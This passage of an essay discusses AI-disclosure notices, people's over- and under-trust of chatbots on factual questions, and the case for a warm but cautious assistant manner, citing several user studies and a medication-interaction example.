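Notices that say an assistant is an AI are suited to preventing deception. They would reduce over-trust only if people accepted wrong answers because they thought a human had given them, and the evidence on factual questions suggests that people defer more to a chatbot. In the survival quiz in Lorraine, people changed their answers about twice as often for a supposed chatbot as for a supposed researcher. Someone asking about drug interactions would find it more useful to be told how often the assistant is wrong about them than to be told that it is an AI.

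### The case for a sociable AI

If an AI is usually right, people who accept more of its answers can make better decisions, even if they also accept more wrong ones. The AI in Kim and colleagues' study made people less accurate because it was wrong half the time. If it had been right 90% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those who saw its unhedged answers would have scored about 83%, compared with 77% for those without the AI.

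Some people also trust chatbots too little. Yazan and colleagues found that some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. A warmer manner might save them some needless checking. But it would also reach the participants who most need a reason to doubt the chatbot, those who never checked anything.

The argument is weakest where a mistake could do serious harm, but a developer can make an assistant both pleasant and cautious. The kitchen assistant could keep its friendly voice and still ask what other medicines the woman takes before it answers, then refer her to a pharmacist when she says warfarin.
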